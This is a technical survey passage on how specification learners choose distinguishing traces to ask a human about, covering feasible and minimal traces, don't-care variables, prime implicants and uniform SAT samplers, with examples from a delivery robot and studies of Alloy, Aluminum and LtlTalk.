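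Random behaviour makes poor questions as well as poor tests. In a simulated warehouse, Shehab and colleagues started with 10,000 candidate machines and compared chosen pairs of trajectories with random feasible pairs. Each answer showed whether an expert's policy acted differently after the two trajectories. With pairs chosen to split a sample of 100 candidates evenly, the learner found the right machine in all 15 trials by length 12. Random pairs had ruled out nothing useful by length 20. The difference was smaller in a patrol task, but random pairs still left an average of 378 of 1,152 candidates at a length by which nearly all trials with chosen pairs had finished. Shah and colleagues also found in simulation that their learner learned less from questions made of random actions than from deliberately ambiguous ones.

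### When the model is wrong or the environment changes

Suppose the manager wants B, a delivery before the next pickup, and the robot has the one-parcel gripper. The learner can't distinguish A from B. Roy and Huang's learner starts from the smallest surviving candidate, so it is more likely to return A. This does no harm until the company fits a tray for five parcels. A robot that follows A may then collect all five before its first delivery, and no one has asked the manager whether that is acceptable.

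A faulty model can cause the same problem from the start. If the robot's log has one step per minute, a robot that swaps parcels at a handover point may well pick up and deliver in the same step. The rule against simultaneous events would then exclude real behaviour on which A and B disagree. A rule that forbids too much is harder to catch than a missing rule because it only removes questions, while a missing rule lets through odd questions that the manager may notice and complain about.

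As a precaution, someone who knows the building could explore the model before the learner relies on it. In *Simulation under Arbitrary Temporal Logic Constraints*, Brunel, Chemouil and colleagues (2019) built a suitable interface for a model checker. The user steps through a run, and at each state the tool marks which events can come next in some complete run of the model that also meets a chosen temporal constraint. A manager who found "pickup" disabled after every pickup would see at once that the model assumes the gripper holds only one parcel. In tests on a hotel's key-card system, the tool took at most 2.3 seconds to compute the options, but Brunel and colleagues did not test it with users.

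A learner can also store all the labels and every formula that agrees with them, instead of only the final hypothesis. When the tray arrives, the learner can search again in the new environment, find "pickup; pickup; deliver" and ask about it. The old labels stay valid as long as the manager's wishes haven't changed. Roy and Huang's learner discards rival formulas that are equivalent relative to the environment, so it would have to generate them again.

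### Feasible but idle, or long

Feasible traces can still be atypical. If the model allows the robot to wait, the idle trace is again one of the shortest traces that separate A from F d. Requiring an event at every step would remove it, but that rule would be wrong for any robot that sometimes waits.

Requiring traces to be feasible can also make questions longer. Without restrictions, one step is enough to separate A from B, but under the rule against simultaneous events it takes three. When Shehab and colleagues put a hallway between the rooms of their patrol task, the shortest sequence of places that reached the last stage grew from three to five. Roy and Huang looked for feasible traces that would contradict deliberately wrong hints in their environments, and where such traces existed, they were 14 to 26 steps long.

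## Short and minimal traces

A feasible trace is still a poor question if a person has to read twenty steps to find the one that matters. Some tools therefore have the solver find the smallest example that meets the constraints, which should be easier to judge. For candidates A and B, the result can be the best available question or one of the worst, depending on how the tool measures size and what it forbids before minimizing.

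### How LtlTalk builds a question

LtlTalk's simulated robot moves on a grid of dry tiles, wet tiles and walls, and picks up items of various shapes and colors. The user types a command, such as "take one red item from (7,4)", and demonstrates it once. The tool then generates a few candidate formulas and looks for a question that distinguishes the two it ranks highest. It has to find a world as well as a trace, because it may rearrange the items and wet tiles for each question.

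Gavran and colleagues give this job to an optimizing solver. Its hard constraints, which every solution must meet, are the distinguishing condition and the rules of the robot's world. Among the solutions that meet them, it tries to minimize two quantities: the length of the trace and the number of facts that are true in the initial world. (Such solvers also accept soft constraints, which cost a penalty when broken. LtlTalk uses them at an earlier stage, to favor formulas that match the words of the command.)

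In the paper's example, four candidates fit the command and the demonstration. The tool first shows a world where the only item at (7,4) is a green triangle, and the robot picks it up. The user rejects this, which eliminates "pick one item of any kind". Next, the robot takes one of two red items without crossing a wet tile. The user accepts, which eliminates "pick every red item" and a candidate that required crossing a wet tile, leaving only "pick one red item".

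The two objectives can conflict. One question might take three steps in a world with five initial facts, and another might take five steps in a world with two. With several objectives, the solver returns a solution that no other solution beats on all of them, so it could return either question, and the choice again depends on the solver's internals. The number of initial facts is also a crude measure of simplicity. Every tile is exactly one of dry, wet or wall, so a flooded world has as many initial facts as a dry one, and minimizing the count mainly removes items.

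Two features of LtlTalk prevent the strangest short traces. Its robot performs exactly one action per step, which rules out simultaneous events and waiting. LtlTalk also learns only tasks that require the robot to act. Any distinguishing trace satisfies one of the two candidates, so even the shortest one completes a task. A and B are not tasks of this kind, because a robot that does nothing satisfies both.

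### Who answered LtlTalk's questions

Gavran and colleagues ran LtlTalk five times on each of ten tasks. It found the target formula in 38 of the 50 runs, with an average of 2.4 questions and 9.6 seconds of waiting. No task averaged more than 3.4 questions or 19.1 seconds. Ten of the 12 failures came from two tasks whose target formulas were larger than the tool's size limit.

The questions clearly helped. Before any question, the target was at the top of the list in only 15 runs. It was among the five candidates in 38 runs, and the questions identified it in all 38. But the number of questions was low partly because narrowing five candidates to one never takes more than four.

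Much of the success also came from other parts of the tool. Without hints from the wording of the command, LtlTalk found the target in 9 of 50 runs. It also assumes that users never demonstrate more than necessary, so it treats every unfinished portion of a demonstration as a rejected trace. Without that assumption, it succeeded in 16 runs. The experiment did not compare minimized questions with arbitrary ones.

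The paper also reports no human participants. Each task came with a target formula, which Gavran and colleagues used to check the result, and the labels presumably came from the same formula or from the researchers themselves. Labeling a trace with a formula is as reliable for a long, cluttered trace as for a short one. The evaluation shows that LtlTalk can generate small questions in under a second on average, but it provides no evidence that people find them easier to answer.

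### Three ways to be smallest

A tool can also fix a trace's length and minimize the events in it, either by counting them or by comparing sets of events. Research on model finders, which are programs that search for examples (called models) satisfying a specification, usually compares sets. Danas and colleagues define one model as smaller than another if it contains a subset of the other's facts. A model is minimal if no smaller model satisfies the specification, and maximal if no larger one does. There can be several minimal models. For example, the formula "x or y" has two, one with only x true and one with only y true.

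For the delivery robot, without any rule against simultaneous events, the three measures give these results:

| What the tool minimizes | A against B | A against F d |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the trace | one step with both a pickup and a delivery | one step in which nothing happens |
| Number of events, at length three | a pickup and a delivery together at any one step, and nothing else | three steps in which nothing happens |
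| Set of events, at length three | any of the three traces above, or "pickup; pickup; deliver" | three steps in which nothing happens |

"Pickup; pickup; deliver" is not minimal by count, because it has three events instead of two. But it is minimal as a set, because removing any one event leaves a trace that no longer distinguishes the candidates. Both candidates accept the trace if either pickup is removed, and both reject it if the delivery is removed. Minimality by sets reduces the 23 distinguishing traces to four, including the good question. The only maximal trace has a pickup and a delivery at every step.

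A tool can use an ordinary SAT solver to find a minimal trace by shrinking a larger one. It starts with any solution and looks for another that drops at least one event and adds none, repeating until there isn't one. Suppose the first solution is two steps with a pickup each, followed by a step with both a pickup and a delivery. If the solver drops the third pickup, the result is "pickup; pickup; deliver", which can't be reduced further. If it drops the first two instead, the result is a single simultaneous pickup and delivery. Minimizing therefore leaves fewer possible traces, but the solver's choice among them is still arbitrary.

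Nelson, Saghafi and colleagues (2013) built this idea into *Aluminum*, a version of Alloy, a model finder that software engineers use to explore their designs. Alloy shows any examples that satisfy the specification, while Aluminum shows only minimal ones. Nelson and colleagues report that the extra computation is small.

Minimal examples are appealing because they contain nothing irrelevant to distract the reader. People read meaning into accidental details. Dyer, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Applying Cognitive Principles to Model-Finding Output*, asked crowd workers to work out the rules of an imaginary feeding ritual from diagrams of singing blobs. Of 224 participants, 30 inferred a rule from the blobs' positions on the screen, which had no meaning. A smaller example has fewer such details, but it still gives every event a definite value, so a minimal trace also specifies that all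 other events did not happen. Leaving irrelevant events unspecified is a separate remedy.

The way facts are encoded can also affect which examples count as small. In *Exploring Scenario Exploration*, Macedo, Cunha and Guimarães asked a model finder for a family of two men and two women in which everyone has at least one relative. They measured an example's size by the number of facts it adds to the emptiest example the problem allows. The smallest families contained parents and children but no married couples, because the specification records each marriage twice, once as "wife" and once as "husband". When they gave parenthood facts three times the weight of marriage facts, the smallest families consisted of two married couples. Under the definition by sets, both kinds of family are minimal without any weights, since removing a marriage would leave two people with no relatives.

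### When the smallest trace is a bad question

Suppose the learner asks about the one-step trace with a simultaneous pickup and delivery, which is easy to read but usually infeasible. The manager would probably reject it because no robot can do that, and the learner would eliminate A. If the manager would let the robot collect two parcels before a delivery, B is wrong too, but the learner would keep B without having asked about that case.

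Applying the feasibility constraints before minimizing, as LtlTalk does, fixes this. If each step allows at most one event, all three measures give "pickup; pickup; deliver" for A against B.

The same rule does not help when comparing A with F d. If the robot may wait, the idle trace is still feasible. Its set of events is empty, so a tool that shows only minimal traces must return it. At length three, the tool would never show the other traces on which the two formulas disagree, including "pickup; deliver; pickup".

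Small examples can hide mistakes in a specification for a similar reason. Macedo and colleagues' specification accidentally allowed brothers and sisters to marry. The smallest families did not show this mistake, but the largest one showed it immediately because it contained as many relationships as the rules allowed. A large example can help an engineer find a missing rule, but it makes a poor yes-or-no question because a person who rejects it could be objecting to any part of it.

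### Students and garbage collectors

Danas and colleagues tested minimal and maximal examples on students in an upper-level logic course at Brown University. In a lab session, the students had specified a garbage collector, which frees memory a program no longer needs. Theirs used reference counting, which frees a memory cell once nothing refers to it. This method fails when cells refer to one another in a cycle, because each cell keeps the next one from being freed even if the program can no longer reach any of them. The students looked at counterexamples showing this failure and had to write a constraint that ruled out every such cycle.

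One group of 35 students saw only minimal counterexamples, and another group of 25 saw only maximal ones. All of them could switch back to ordinary Alloy output, and many did:

| | Minimal examples | Maximal examples |
|---|---|---|
| Students at the start | 35 | 25 |
| Switched back to ordinary output | 28 | 10 |
| Remained | 7 | 15 |
| Ruled out all cycles (correct) | 3 | 2 |
| Ruled out only cells that refer to themselves | 3 | 5 |
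| Proposed an irrelevant change | 1 | 8 |

The smallest cycle is a single cell that refers to itself, so the minimal examples kept drawing attention to that case. Three of the seven remaining students banned only that case and still allowed all longer cycles. The maximal examples also contained longer cycles, but they did not prevent the same mistake. Danas and colleagues suspect that the way the examples were drawn was to blame. The first maximal example had three prominent loops from a cell to itself, while Alloy drew a cycle of two cells as one line with an arrowhead at each end, which is easy to miss.

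Among the students who stayed, 43 percent of the minimal group and 13 percent of the maximal group found the right constraint. That comparison is of little use, because students who persist with a frustrating tool are unlikely to be typical of their group. Among everyone who started, the success rates were 9 and 8 percent. The study also had no group assigned to ordinary output from the beginning, so it can't show whether either kind of example was worse than an arbitrary one. The high dropout rate is more informative. Four in five students gave up on minimal examples when they had an alternative, and many said in the lab that the new output frustrated them.

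Another difference is that the students had to generalize from the examples to a rule, and a narrow set of examples encouraged a rule that was too narrow. The manager only has to judge the trace on the screen, because the learner does the generalizing. Fixation on the simplest case may therefore matter less for labelling than for debugging, though a person who finds the questions pointless may still stop answering them.

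### Evidence from crowd workers

Results from a larger group favored minimal examples somewhat more. Danas (2016), in *User Evaluation Framework for Model Finding Research*, asked crowd workers to guess which line of a specification was faulty until they got it right. One specification was a grading policy that let students grade their own assignments. Workers who saw minimal counterexamples needed 2.5 attempts on average, compared with 3.6 for those who saw ordinary ones. For the other specification, an address book in which a name could lead nowhere, the averages were 4.2 with minimal counterexamples and 4.4 with ordinary ones, too close to count as a difference. About two dozen Brown undergraduates who knew Alloy well did no better with minimal examples on either specification.

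The workers spent only about a minute and a half on each task, and Danas suspects that they did not read the examples carefully. This weakens even the favorable result. People also disagreed about which examples they would like to see. When crowd workers ranked four counterexamples by usefulness, the last two left in the count were a large one with 66 votes and a minimal one with 63.

Danas and colleagues came closest to a labelling test when they trained 320 crowd workers for a later experiment. The workers read a specification in plain English, one rule at a time. After each new rule, they marked each of several small examples as allowed or forbidden. From the second rule on, the forbidden examples obeyed every earlier rule and broke only the newest. Such an example is much like a distinguishing trace, because the specification accepts it without the new rule and rejects it with the rule.

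All the examples in the training were minimal. The workers took less than a minute per rule on average, so people without training in logic can evidently do such tasks quickly. But Danas and colleagues set a pass mark of 55 percent for one specification and 70 percent for the other, and about 40 percent of the workers fell short in each case. Random clicking would score about 50 percent, so those who failed the 55 percent mark did little better than chance, if at all.

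These figures don't give an error rate for minimal examples. Danas and colleagues chose the pass marks after looking at the distribution of scores, and some workers may have been clicking at random for the money. No group trained on larger examples, so we can't tell from the training whether minimality helped or hurt. The workers were also applying a written rule, whereas the manager has to judge traces against an unwritten intention. Experiments in which people label traces according to what they want are closer to the manager's situation.

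Members of the same research group were later cautious about minimality. Krishnamurthi and Nelson conclude in *The Human in Formal Methods* that minimal output is intuitively appealing but does not necessarily help people understand a system. Dyer and colleagues call the results for minimality "at best lukewarm" and say they know of no formal user study of the competing ways to select examples.

### Starting small and adding

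Aluminum is meant to help users explore beyond the minimal example. They can add a fact to it, see which other facts could consistently be added, and backtrack. In principle, users can reach every model this way, because each consists of a minimal model plus some further facts, as Danas points out. The students who worked on the garbage collector used Alloy's normal interface, with only the choice of examples changed, so the study tested minimal examples without the exploration features meant to compensate for their narrowness.

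*The Power of “Why” and “Why Not”* (Nelson, Danas and colleagues, 2017) shows how extending a small example can reveal a mistake in the specification that the example alone doesn't show. The paper's tool, Amalgam, also builds on Alloy. In one example, an engineer specifies trees, which are networks without cycles, but forgets to forbid links from a node to itself. The smallest non-empty example is a single node with no links, which looks correct. Amalgam reports that the specification would also allow a link from that node to itself. The engineer can add the link, see the faulty tree and start looking for the missing rule.

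The same method works on the robot's idle trace. If the manager responds by adding a pickup at step 1, the only trace of length three with at most one event per step that still separates A from F d is "pickup; deliver; pickup".

This requires the manager to do more than answer yes or no, because choosing which event to add means writing part of the example. Adding a pickup is still far easier than writing a formula. In common cases, the learner can add the event itself, for example by requiring a pickup so that the question is not vacuous. Dyer and colleagues list Aluminum's method among the ideas that model finders could still use.

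Their own experiments suggest another way to give a small example context. In a small think-aloud study, some participants could switch between an example that broke a rule and a closely related one that obeyed it. They tended to identify the rules faster and with less frustration than participants who saw less closely matched examples. For the delivery robot, the learner could show "pickup; pickup; deliver" next to "pickup; deliver", which the manager has already accepted, so that the extra pickup stands out.

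## Variables that do not affect the question

Even a minimal trace gives every event a value at every step. "Pickup; pickup; deliver" fixes six variables, and the manager can't see which of them the question is about. For candidates A and B, four matter: the pickups at steps 1 and 2, the absence of a delivery at step 2, and the delivery at step 3. Adding a delivery at step 1 or a pickup at step 3 would change neither verdict.

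Those two are don't-care variables, meaning their values do not affect which candidate accepts the trace. If the solver sets both to false, the manager sees the ordinary trace. If it sets either to true, a pickup and a delivery happen at the same time, and the same question looks absurd.

More detailed models make this worse. Suppose the robot's log also records five facts that neither candidate mentions, such as whether the lights are on, whether the loading door is open and whether an alarm is sounding. Over three steps these add 15 variables, so "pickup; pickup; deliver" has 2^15 = 32,768 versions. If the two event variables are also free, 131,072 traces correspond to the same question.

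### Partial traces

A partial assignment gives values to some variables and leaves the others open. A completion fills in the open ones. If every completion makes a formula true, the partial assignment is an implicant of that formula. It is a prime implicant if removing any one of its values would make it no longer an implicant.

The formula here is "A and not B". At length three, without the extra facts, it has exactly four prime implicants, which together cover all 23 distinguishing traces:

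| What the partial trace fixes | What it leaves open | Completions | Completions with no simultaneous events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickup and delivery at step 3 | steps 1 and 2 | 16 | 0 |
| Pickups at steps 1 and 2, no delivery at step 2, delivery at step 3 | delivery at step 1, pickup at step 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Pickup and delivery at step 2, nothing at step 3 | step 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Pickup and delivery at step 1, nothing afterwards | nothing | 1 | 0 |

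The completions add up to 25 rather than 23 because two traces fit both the first and second rows. The 23 traces amount to only four different questions. Choosing better don't-care values can make only one of them natural, the double pickup. In the others, the simultaneous pickup and delivery distinguishes the candidates.

The pair of candidates determines which variables are don't-cares. If the learner compares B with G(p → F X d), which requires a strictly later delivery, a pickup at step 3 would make the trace violate both candidates, so the trace can distinguish them only if that pickup is absent.

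The tool also has to preserve the half of the distinguishing condition that the witness satisfies, because checking that the candidates still disagree isn't enough. Suppose one candidate requires a pickup at step 1 and another forbids it. Every trace separates them, so a tool that checked only for disagreement could leave the whole trace open, including the pickup that decides which candidate is right.

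### Dropping values one at a time

The simplest way to find a prime implicant is to shrink the witness greedily:

1. Write the witness as a list of literals, each stating the value of one variable.
2. Leave out one literal and ask the solver for a completion of the rest that violates "A and not B".
3. If no such completion exists, drop the literal for good. Otherwise put it back.
4. Go on until every literal has had its turn.

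For "pickup; pickup; deliver", this takes six solver calls:

| Literal left out | A completion that fails to separate A from B | Result |
|---|---|---|
| pickup at step 1 | "nothing; pickup; deliver", which both accept | keep |
| pickup at step 2 | "pickup; nothing; deliver", which both accept | keep |
| no pickup at step 3 | none | drop |
| no delivery at step 1 | none | drop |
| no delivery at step 2 | "pickup; pickup and delivery; deliver", which both accept | keep |
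| delivery at step 3 | "pickup; pickup; nothing", which both reject | keep |

Each check has to account for the variables already dropped. Consider again the witness with a pickup at steps 1 and 2 and both events at step 3. The tool can drop the pickup at step 1, because the simultaneous events at step 3 are enough to separate the candidates. It can instead drop the pickup at step 3, because the double pickup also separates them. But it can't drop both, because the trace could then be completed as "nothing; pickup; deliver", which doesn't separate them.

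The result therefore depends on the order in which the tool tries the literals. If it tries the pickup at step 3 first, it ends with four literals, and the ordinary trace is one of the completions. If it tries the pickup at step 1 first, it ends with only two, a pickup and a delivery both at step 3, so they happen at the same instant in every completion.

Both results are irreducible, but only the two-literal one is the smallest possible. The gap can be much wider. Dillig, Dillig and colleagues give an example in *Minimum Satisfying Assignments for SMT*, using the formula "x + y + w > 0 or x + y + z + w < 5" over the integers. Setting x, y and w to −1 and z to 5 satisfies it, and removing any one of these values would allow the formula to be false. Yet setting z to 0 satisfies it for all values of the other three variables. Their algorithm finds a true minimum by searching over sets of variables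 to leave open and abandoning any branch that can't beat the best set so far. On about 400 formulas from a program analysis tool, this took about 25 times as long as finding any solution. Each variable has a weight, and the total weight of the variables kept in the greedy results was on average 30.6 percent above the minimum.

For the robot, computing the smallest partial trace would be a mistake, because the longer one contains the good question. As with minimal traces, the tool has to apply feasibility rules first. If each step allows at most one event, the tool only has to check the feasible completions. Three literals are then enough for "pickup; pickup; deliver", because the pickup at step 2 already rules out a delivery there.

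Small queries seem to suit people in a related task. *Automated Error Diagnosis Using Abductive Inference*, by Dillig, Dillig and Aiken, describes a technique that asks programmers small, relevant questions to help them decide whether a verification tool's warning is a real bug. Compared with classifying warnings by hand, the technique raised programmers' accuracy from 33 to 90 percent and cut the time per warning from about five minutes to under one. This comparison doesn't separate the benefit of small questions from the benefit of having questions at all.

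Making one solver call per literal is slow for long traces. *Entailing Generalization Boosts Enumeration* (Fried, Nadel and colleagues, 2024) describes a faster first step. The tool gives the solver the negated formula together with all the witness's values. The values contradict the negated formula, and many solvers can report a subset of them that is enough to cause the contradiction. This subset, called an unsatisfiable core, is an implicant of the original formula. It may still contain unnecessary values, which the one-at-a-time method can then remove.

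An even faster check treats open variables as "unknown" and evaluates the formula directly, but it can miss variables that don't matter. In "(a and b) or (a and not b)", setting a to true is enough, but with b unknown, both halves and the whole formula evaluate to unknown. *Entailment vs. Verification for Partial-assignment Satisfiability and Enumeration* (Sebastiani, 2025) distinguishes the two standards. A partial assignment entails a formula if every completion satisfies it, and verifies it if direct evaluation gives "true". A tool that relies on verification therefore never hides a value that matters, though it may show the manager some that don't.

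### Shrinking the trace, not the encoding

Engineers encountered this problem in bounded model checking, where a solver's failing run may contain thousands of signal values. *Minimal Assignments for Bounded Model Checking*, by Ravi and Somenzi, illustrates it with a puzzle in which four children must cross a bridge at night with one flashlight, at most two at a time. Two inputs choose who walks next, and they matter only when nobody is crossing. But in the solver's trace the inputs change mid-crossing, and the reader has to work out that these changes have no effect.

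Ravi and Somenzi removed only 2 to 7 percent of the variables when they shrank the solver's assignment directly, because the translation to clauses adds a variable for each intermediate result and clauses that tie it to its inputs. *Minimizing Models for Tseitin-Encoded SAT Instances*, by Iser, Sinz and Taghdiri, gives an example. Setting a to true is enough to satisfy "a or (b and c)". But if the translation adds a variable x for "b and c", the solver must give x a value. Setting x to false then requires b or c to be false, so one of them stays in the assignment even though it does not affect the result. Fionda and Greco's translation of temporal formulas has the same effect, because it adds a variable for every subformula at every step.

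The solution is to remove values only from those that describe the behaviour, and to check that the rest of these still force the outcome. Ravi and Somenzi start with the initial state and the inputs, and drop each value that isn't needed for the failure. On 15 examples, after a quick first pass, this removed 71 percent of those values on average. It was sometimes very slow, taking about 2,300 seconds to shrink one 61-step trace that the solver had found in 27. They restarted the solver for every check and expected a solver that could reuse its earlier work to do better. Iser and colleagues instead begin by using the structure of the translation to discard irrelevant parts. On one formula with 835 input variables, their method removed 781 with this step and none without it, in well under a second.

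*Abstract Alloy Instances* (Ringert and Sullivan, 2023) applies the idea to the model finder Alloy. An abstract instance has a lower bound, the facts that must be present, and an upper bound, the facts that may be present. Every choice of the optional facts that obeys the specification's general rules must still show what the user asked to see. In the grading example, where a student can grade their own work, Alloy's counterexample has three assignments, two classes, two students and a professor. The abstract version keeps one assignment, one class and the student who both assists the class and wrote the work.

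On 78 Alloy specifications, the abstract examples were often less than half the size of the originals. Most took under ten seconds to compute, but 17 took longer, and nearly all of the slow ones came from specifications that put their elements in a sequence. Traces are sequences of steps, so they may also be slow to abstract, and the tool does not yet support Alloy's temporal commands. Ringert and Sullivan also found that the first ten examples Alloy returned often reduced to one or two abstract ones, so much of the apparent variety in a solver's output may be variation in don't-cares. To get a different question for the same pair, a learner can block the whole partial trace instead of one completion of it.

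### Filling the gaps

Once the tool knows what is open, it still has to show the manager something. The obvious options behave differently for events, which happen at an instant, and for background facts, which last:

| Filling | Delivery at step 1 and pickup at step 3 | Lights, doors and other background facts |
|---|---|---|
| Leave blank | The manager sees two pickups, a delivery and two gaps | The manager has to imagine them |
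| Set to false | Gives the ordinary trace | May put the robot in a dark building with an empty battery |
| Copy from a demonstration | "Pickup; deliver" has no delivery at step 1, but no step 3 to copy | Realistic, if the steps of the two traces correspond |
| Use the most typical value | Gives the ordinary trace if most steps have neither event | Each value is plausible alone, but the combination may not be |
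| Hold constant over time | Copies the pickup at step 2 into step 3, where it meets the delivery | Avoids pointless changes, but needs a starting value |

Setting every irrelevant variable to false gives a natural trace only if false is a natural value for those variables. For example, a battery level stored as seven true/false digits becomes zero, which is a strange charge for a working robot. *Making the Most of BMC Counterexamples* (Groce and Kroening, 2004) addresses a related problem. Program traces are often hard to understand because of the values a solver picked, so the paper simplifies those values at the level of the programming language, for example as numbers, rather than as individual bits.

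Choosing each value separately can produce an infeasible trace even when every choice is sensible. Suppose the robot divides its time evenly among three aisles, and the model has one variable per aisle. Each variable is false two thirds of the time, so choosing the most common value for each puts the robot in no aisle. The tool can avoid this by passing the problem back to an optimizing solver, with the values that matter and the rules of the environment as hard constraints and the preferred values for the other variables as soft ones. The solver then drops a preference when it would make the trace infeasible.

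A sensible default would be to leave out unneeded events, copy the background values from the start of a demonstration, and keep them constant until something in the trace has to change them. This needs only one accepted trace, whereas choosing typical values needs a model of ordinary behaviour.

Leaving values blank avoids such assumptions, but it can make a trace hard to follow. Ravi and Somenzi note that a reduced trace may establish that two signals are equal without giving the value of either, so the reader has to reconstruct what happened. Similarly, a trace for the robot could show that it is in the same aisle as the parcel without showing which aisle. Ringert and Sullivan offer two displays, one with the irrelevant part in gray and one without it. They left a study of how either display helps users to future work.

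### When an irrelevant detail decides the label

A variable can be irrelevant to both candidates and still matter a lot to the person. Suppose the manager lets the robot collect two parcels before a delivery but wants it to stop whenever an alarm sounds. The learner's candidates mention only pickups and deliveries. The solver returns "pickup; pickup; deliver" with the alarm sounding at step 2, and the manager rejects it because the robot didn't stop. The learner wrongly concludes that double pickups are forbidden, so it eliminates A, which allows them, and keeps B, which doesn't.

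The manager is right that the behaviour is unacceptable, but the learner wrongly assumes that the right specification is among its candidates. They mention only pickups and deliveries, so none of them can express the rule about alarms. If the candidates could mention the alarm, the same label would be harmless, because the learner would be right to reject A, which has no alarm rule, and could go on to a formula that has one. Roy and Huang's experiments could not reveal this problem because the right formula was always among the candidates and the simulated teacher judged behaviour by that formula alone.

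These errors also tend to push the learner towards stricter specifications. The manager has to be content with everything in a trace to accept it, including the double pickup, but can reject it over any one detail. A rejection eliminates whichever candidate accepts the trace, even if the objection has nothing to do with the double pickup. Acceptances are more reliable but can still mislead, since a manager might allow a double pickup only because the trace also shows a rush order.

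The risk of a wrong label grows quickly with the number of irrelevant values shown. If each of 15 such values had an independent 2 percent chance of provoking a rejection, about 26 percent of otherwise acceptable traces would get the wrong label for the question. With three values, the figure would be about 6 percent. The 2 percent is only for illustration, and real objections are not independent, but the calculation shows why a tool's design should account for details that don't affect its logic.

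### Finding out what the person objected to

The learner could ask for the reason. Roy and Huang's learner already has suitable questions. For example, it can ask "Does anything happen that should not happen?" and then ask which event it is and when it shouldn't happen. Other questions cover missing events, wrong order, unfinished tasks and repetition. But the learner asks the general question at most once in a run, and the answers never change a label, so the manager's remark about the alarm would not restore A. To restore it, the learner would have to withdraw the label, show the trace again without the alarm, and preferably add the alarm to the vocabulary of its candidates.

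A person asked for a reason may have two objections and mention only one, and someone has to translate a free-form answer into a formula. A fixed menu of reasons is easier to process but doesn't cover every case. Roy and Huang's simulated teacher knew the right formula, yet for 10 of the 20 targets on free traces, none of the question types fitted.

A second approach needs only labels. The tool shows two traces with the same four relevant values but different irrelevant details. If the manager accepts one and rejects the other, an irrelevant detail has affected at least one label, and the learner should not use the rejection against A. If only one of the 15 details is responsible, the tool can find it with at most four more questions by changing half of the remaining candidates at a time. Two rejections are less informative, because the manager may object to the double pickup, to an irrelevant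 detail that both traces share, or to a different one in each. Flipping every don't-care value between the traces rules out a shared detail, but it tends to make at least one of the traces bizarre.

In that case, the tool could also show the manager a harmless trace for comparison. It would keep the alarm but remove the second pickup, leaving "pickup; nothing; deliver", which both candidates accept. If the manager rejects this trace too, the double pickup can't be the whole reason. If the manager accepts it, the second pickup is probably the reason, although it might be objectionable only during an alarm.

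Hiding the irrelevant variables prevents the manager from objecting to an alarm that the solver switched on for no reason. It also requires a rule for labels on partial traces, because other candidates may accept some completions and reject others. For example, G(p → F X d) accepts "pickup; pickup; deliver" but rejects the versions with a pickup at step 3. The cautious rule eliminates a candidate only if it contradicts the label on every completion. If the manager accepts the trace, this rule still eliminates B and keeps G(p → F X d), but it eliminates fewer candidates than a label on a complete trace would.

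A more serious problem with hiding variables is that the manager has no chance to mention the alarm. The manager sees only two pickups and a delivery, and will probably picture an ordinary day and accept. The learner correctly keeps A, and eventually returns a specification that allows the robot to continue collecting parcels while the alarm sounds.

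## Sampling many traces instead of taking the first

The remedies so far try to improve a single witness. If the witness distinguishes the candidates only by a simultaneous pickup and delivery, changing its don't-care values cannot remove that event. A tool can instead draw many distinguishing traces and choose among them. Random draws also make the question depend less on the solver's variable order and polarity, especially if every solution is about equally likely.

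### Random guesses

The simplest uniform sampler tosses a coin for every variable and discards the result unless it satisfies the formula. This works well for candidates A and B at length three, where 23 of the 64 possible traces distinguish them, but on most large formulas nearly every random assignment fails.

*Designing Samplers is Easy* (Golia, Soos and colleagues, 2021) describes CMSGen, a sampler that uses a SAT solver but makes each of the solver's guesses at random, both the variable and its value. After every 100 conflicts, it undoes its guesses and restarts, keeping the learned clauses, so that it doesn't get stuck in a region without solutions.

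Propagation still skews the result, as it did for "x₁ or x₂", where coin tosses produced solutions with a single true variable too often. Golia and colleagues do not claim that CMSGen samples uniformly on every formula, and note that someone could construct formulas on which it does badly.

### Cutting the solutions into cells

The UniGen family of samplers offers a guarantee. It relies on XOR constraints, each of which requires the number of true variables in some randomly chosen set to be odd, or to be even. Each constraint keeps about half of the solutions, so l of them divide the solutions into 2^l nearly equal groups, as *Approximating Pareto Frontiers in Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization via Hashing and Randomization* (2026) explains. Meel, Vardi and colleagues (2015), in *Constrained Sampling and Counting*, describe how UniGen uses these groups, which they call cells:

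1. Estimate the number of solutions.
2. Generate enough random XOR constraints to make the cells small.
3. Pick a cell at random and have the solver list every solution in it.
4. Return one of the listed solutions at random.

A real tool would simply list the robot's 23 traces, but they show how the cells work. Suppose one constraint concerns the pickup at step 1 and the delivery at step 2, and another concerns the delivery at step 1 and the pickup at step 2. The 23 traces then fall into four cells:

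| | Second pair: odd number true | Second pair: even number true |
|---|---|---|
| First pair: odd number true | 7 traces | 6 traces |
| First pair: even number true | 5 traces | 5 traces |

"Pickup; pickup; deliver" is in the cell with seven traces. With these two constraints, its probability is 1/4 × 1/7, or 1 in 28, while a trace in a cell with five has a probability of 1 in 20. Choosing the constraints at random evens out such differences. UniGen guarantees that each solution's probability is within a chosen factor of uniform, although it may occasionally return nothing.

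Meel and colleagues drew four million samples from a formula with about 16,000 solutions and could not distinguish UniGen's frequencies statistically from those of a perfectly uniform sampler. UniGen also handled formulas with about half a million variables. Its long XOR constraints slow sampling because they are hard for SAT solvers. Building the constraints only from variables that determine all the others helps. If the robot's events determine every helper variable in the encoding, the six event variables are enough.

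Helper variables can also bias the sample. If an encoding leaves some of them free, one trace corresponds to several solutions, and a sampler that is uniform over solutions returns that trace too often. A projected sampler avoids this by drawing uniformly over assignments to the variables that describe the trace.

### Testing a sampler

Checking a sampler by counting how often each solution appears is impractical for large formulas. Meel, Pote and Chakraborty (2020), in *On Testing of Samplers*, note that formulas with more than 2^70 solutions are common, so even a large sample would contain almost none of them twice. A tester called Barbarik reduces the problem to two solutions at a time:

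1. Draw one solution from the sampler under test and one from a trusted uniform sampler.
2. Build a new formula that only these two solutions satisfy, apart from the values of some extra variables.
3. Run the sampler many times on the new formula and check whether it returns the two about equally often.
4. Repeat with new pairs, and reject the sampler if a split is too uneven.

In step 1, a biased sampler tends to return a solution that it produces too often, while the trusted sampler often returns one that the biased sampler rarely produces. The test assumes that the sampler being tested treats the two solutions the same way in the new formula as in the original, and nobody knows how to check this assumption.

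Golia and colleagues used Barbarik to help design CMSGen. They ran it on versions with different settings, such as when to restart, and changed the settings according to the number of rejections. Barbarik accepted the final version on all 50 test formulas. CMSGen was also about 420 times as fast as UniGen3, a recent version of UniGen, on other formulas that both finished within two hours.

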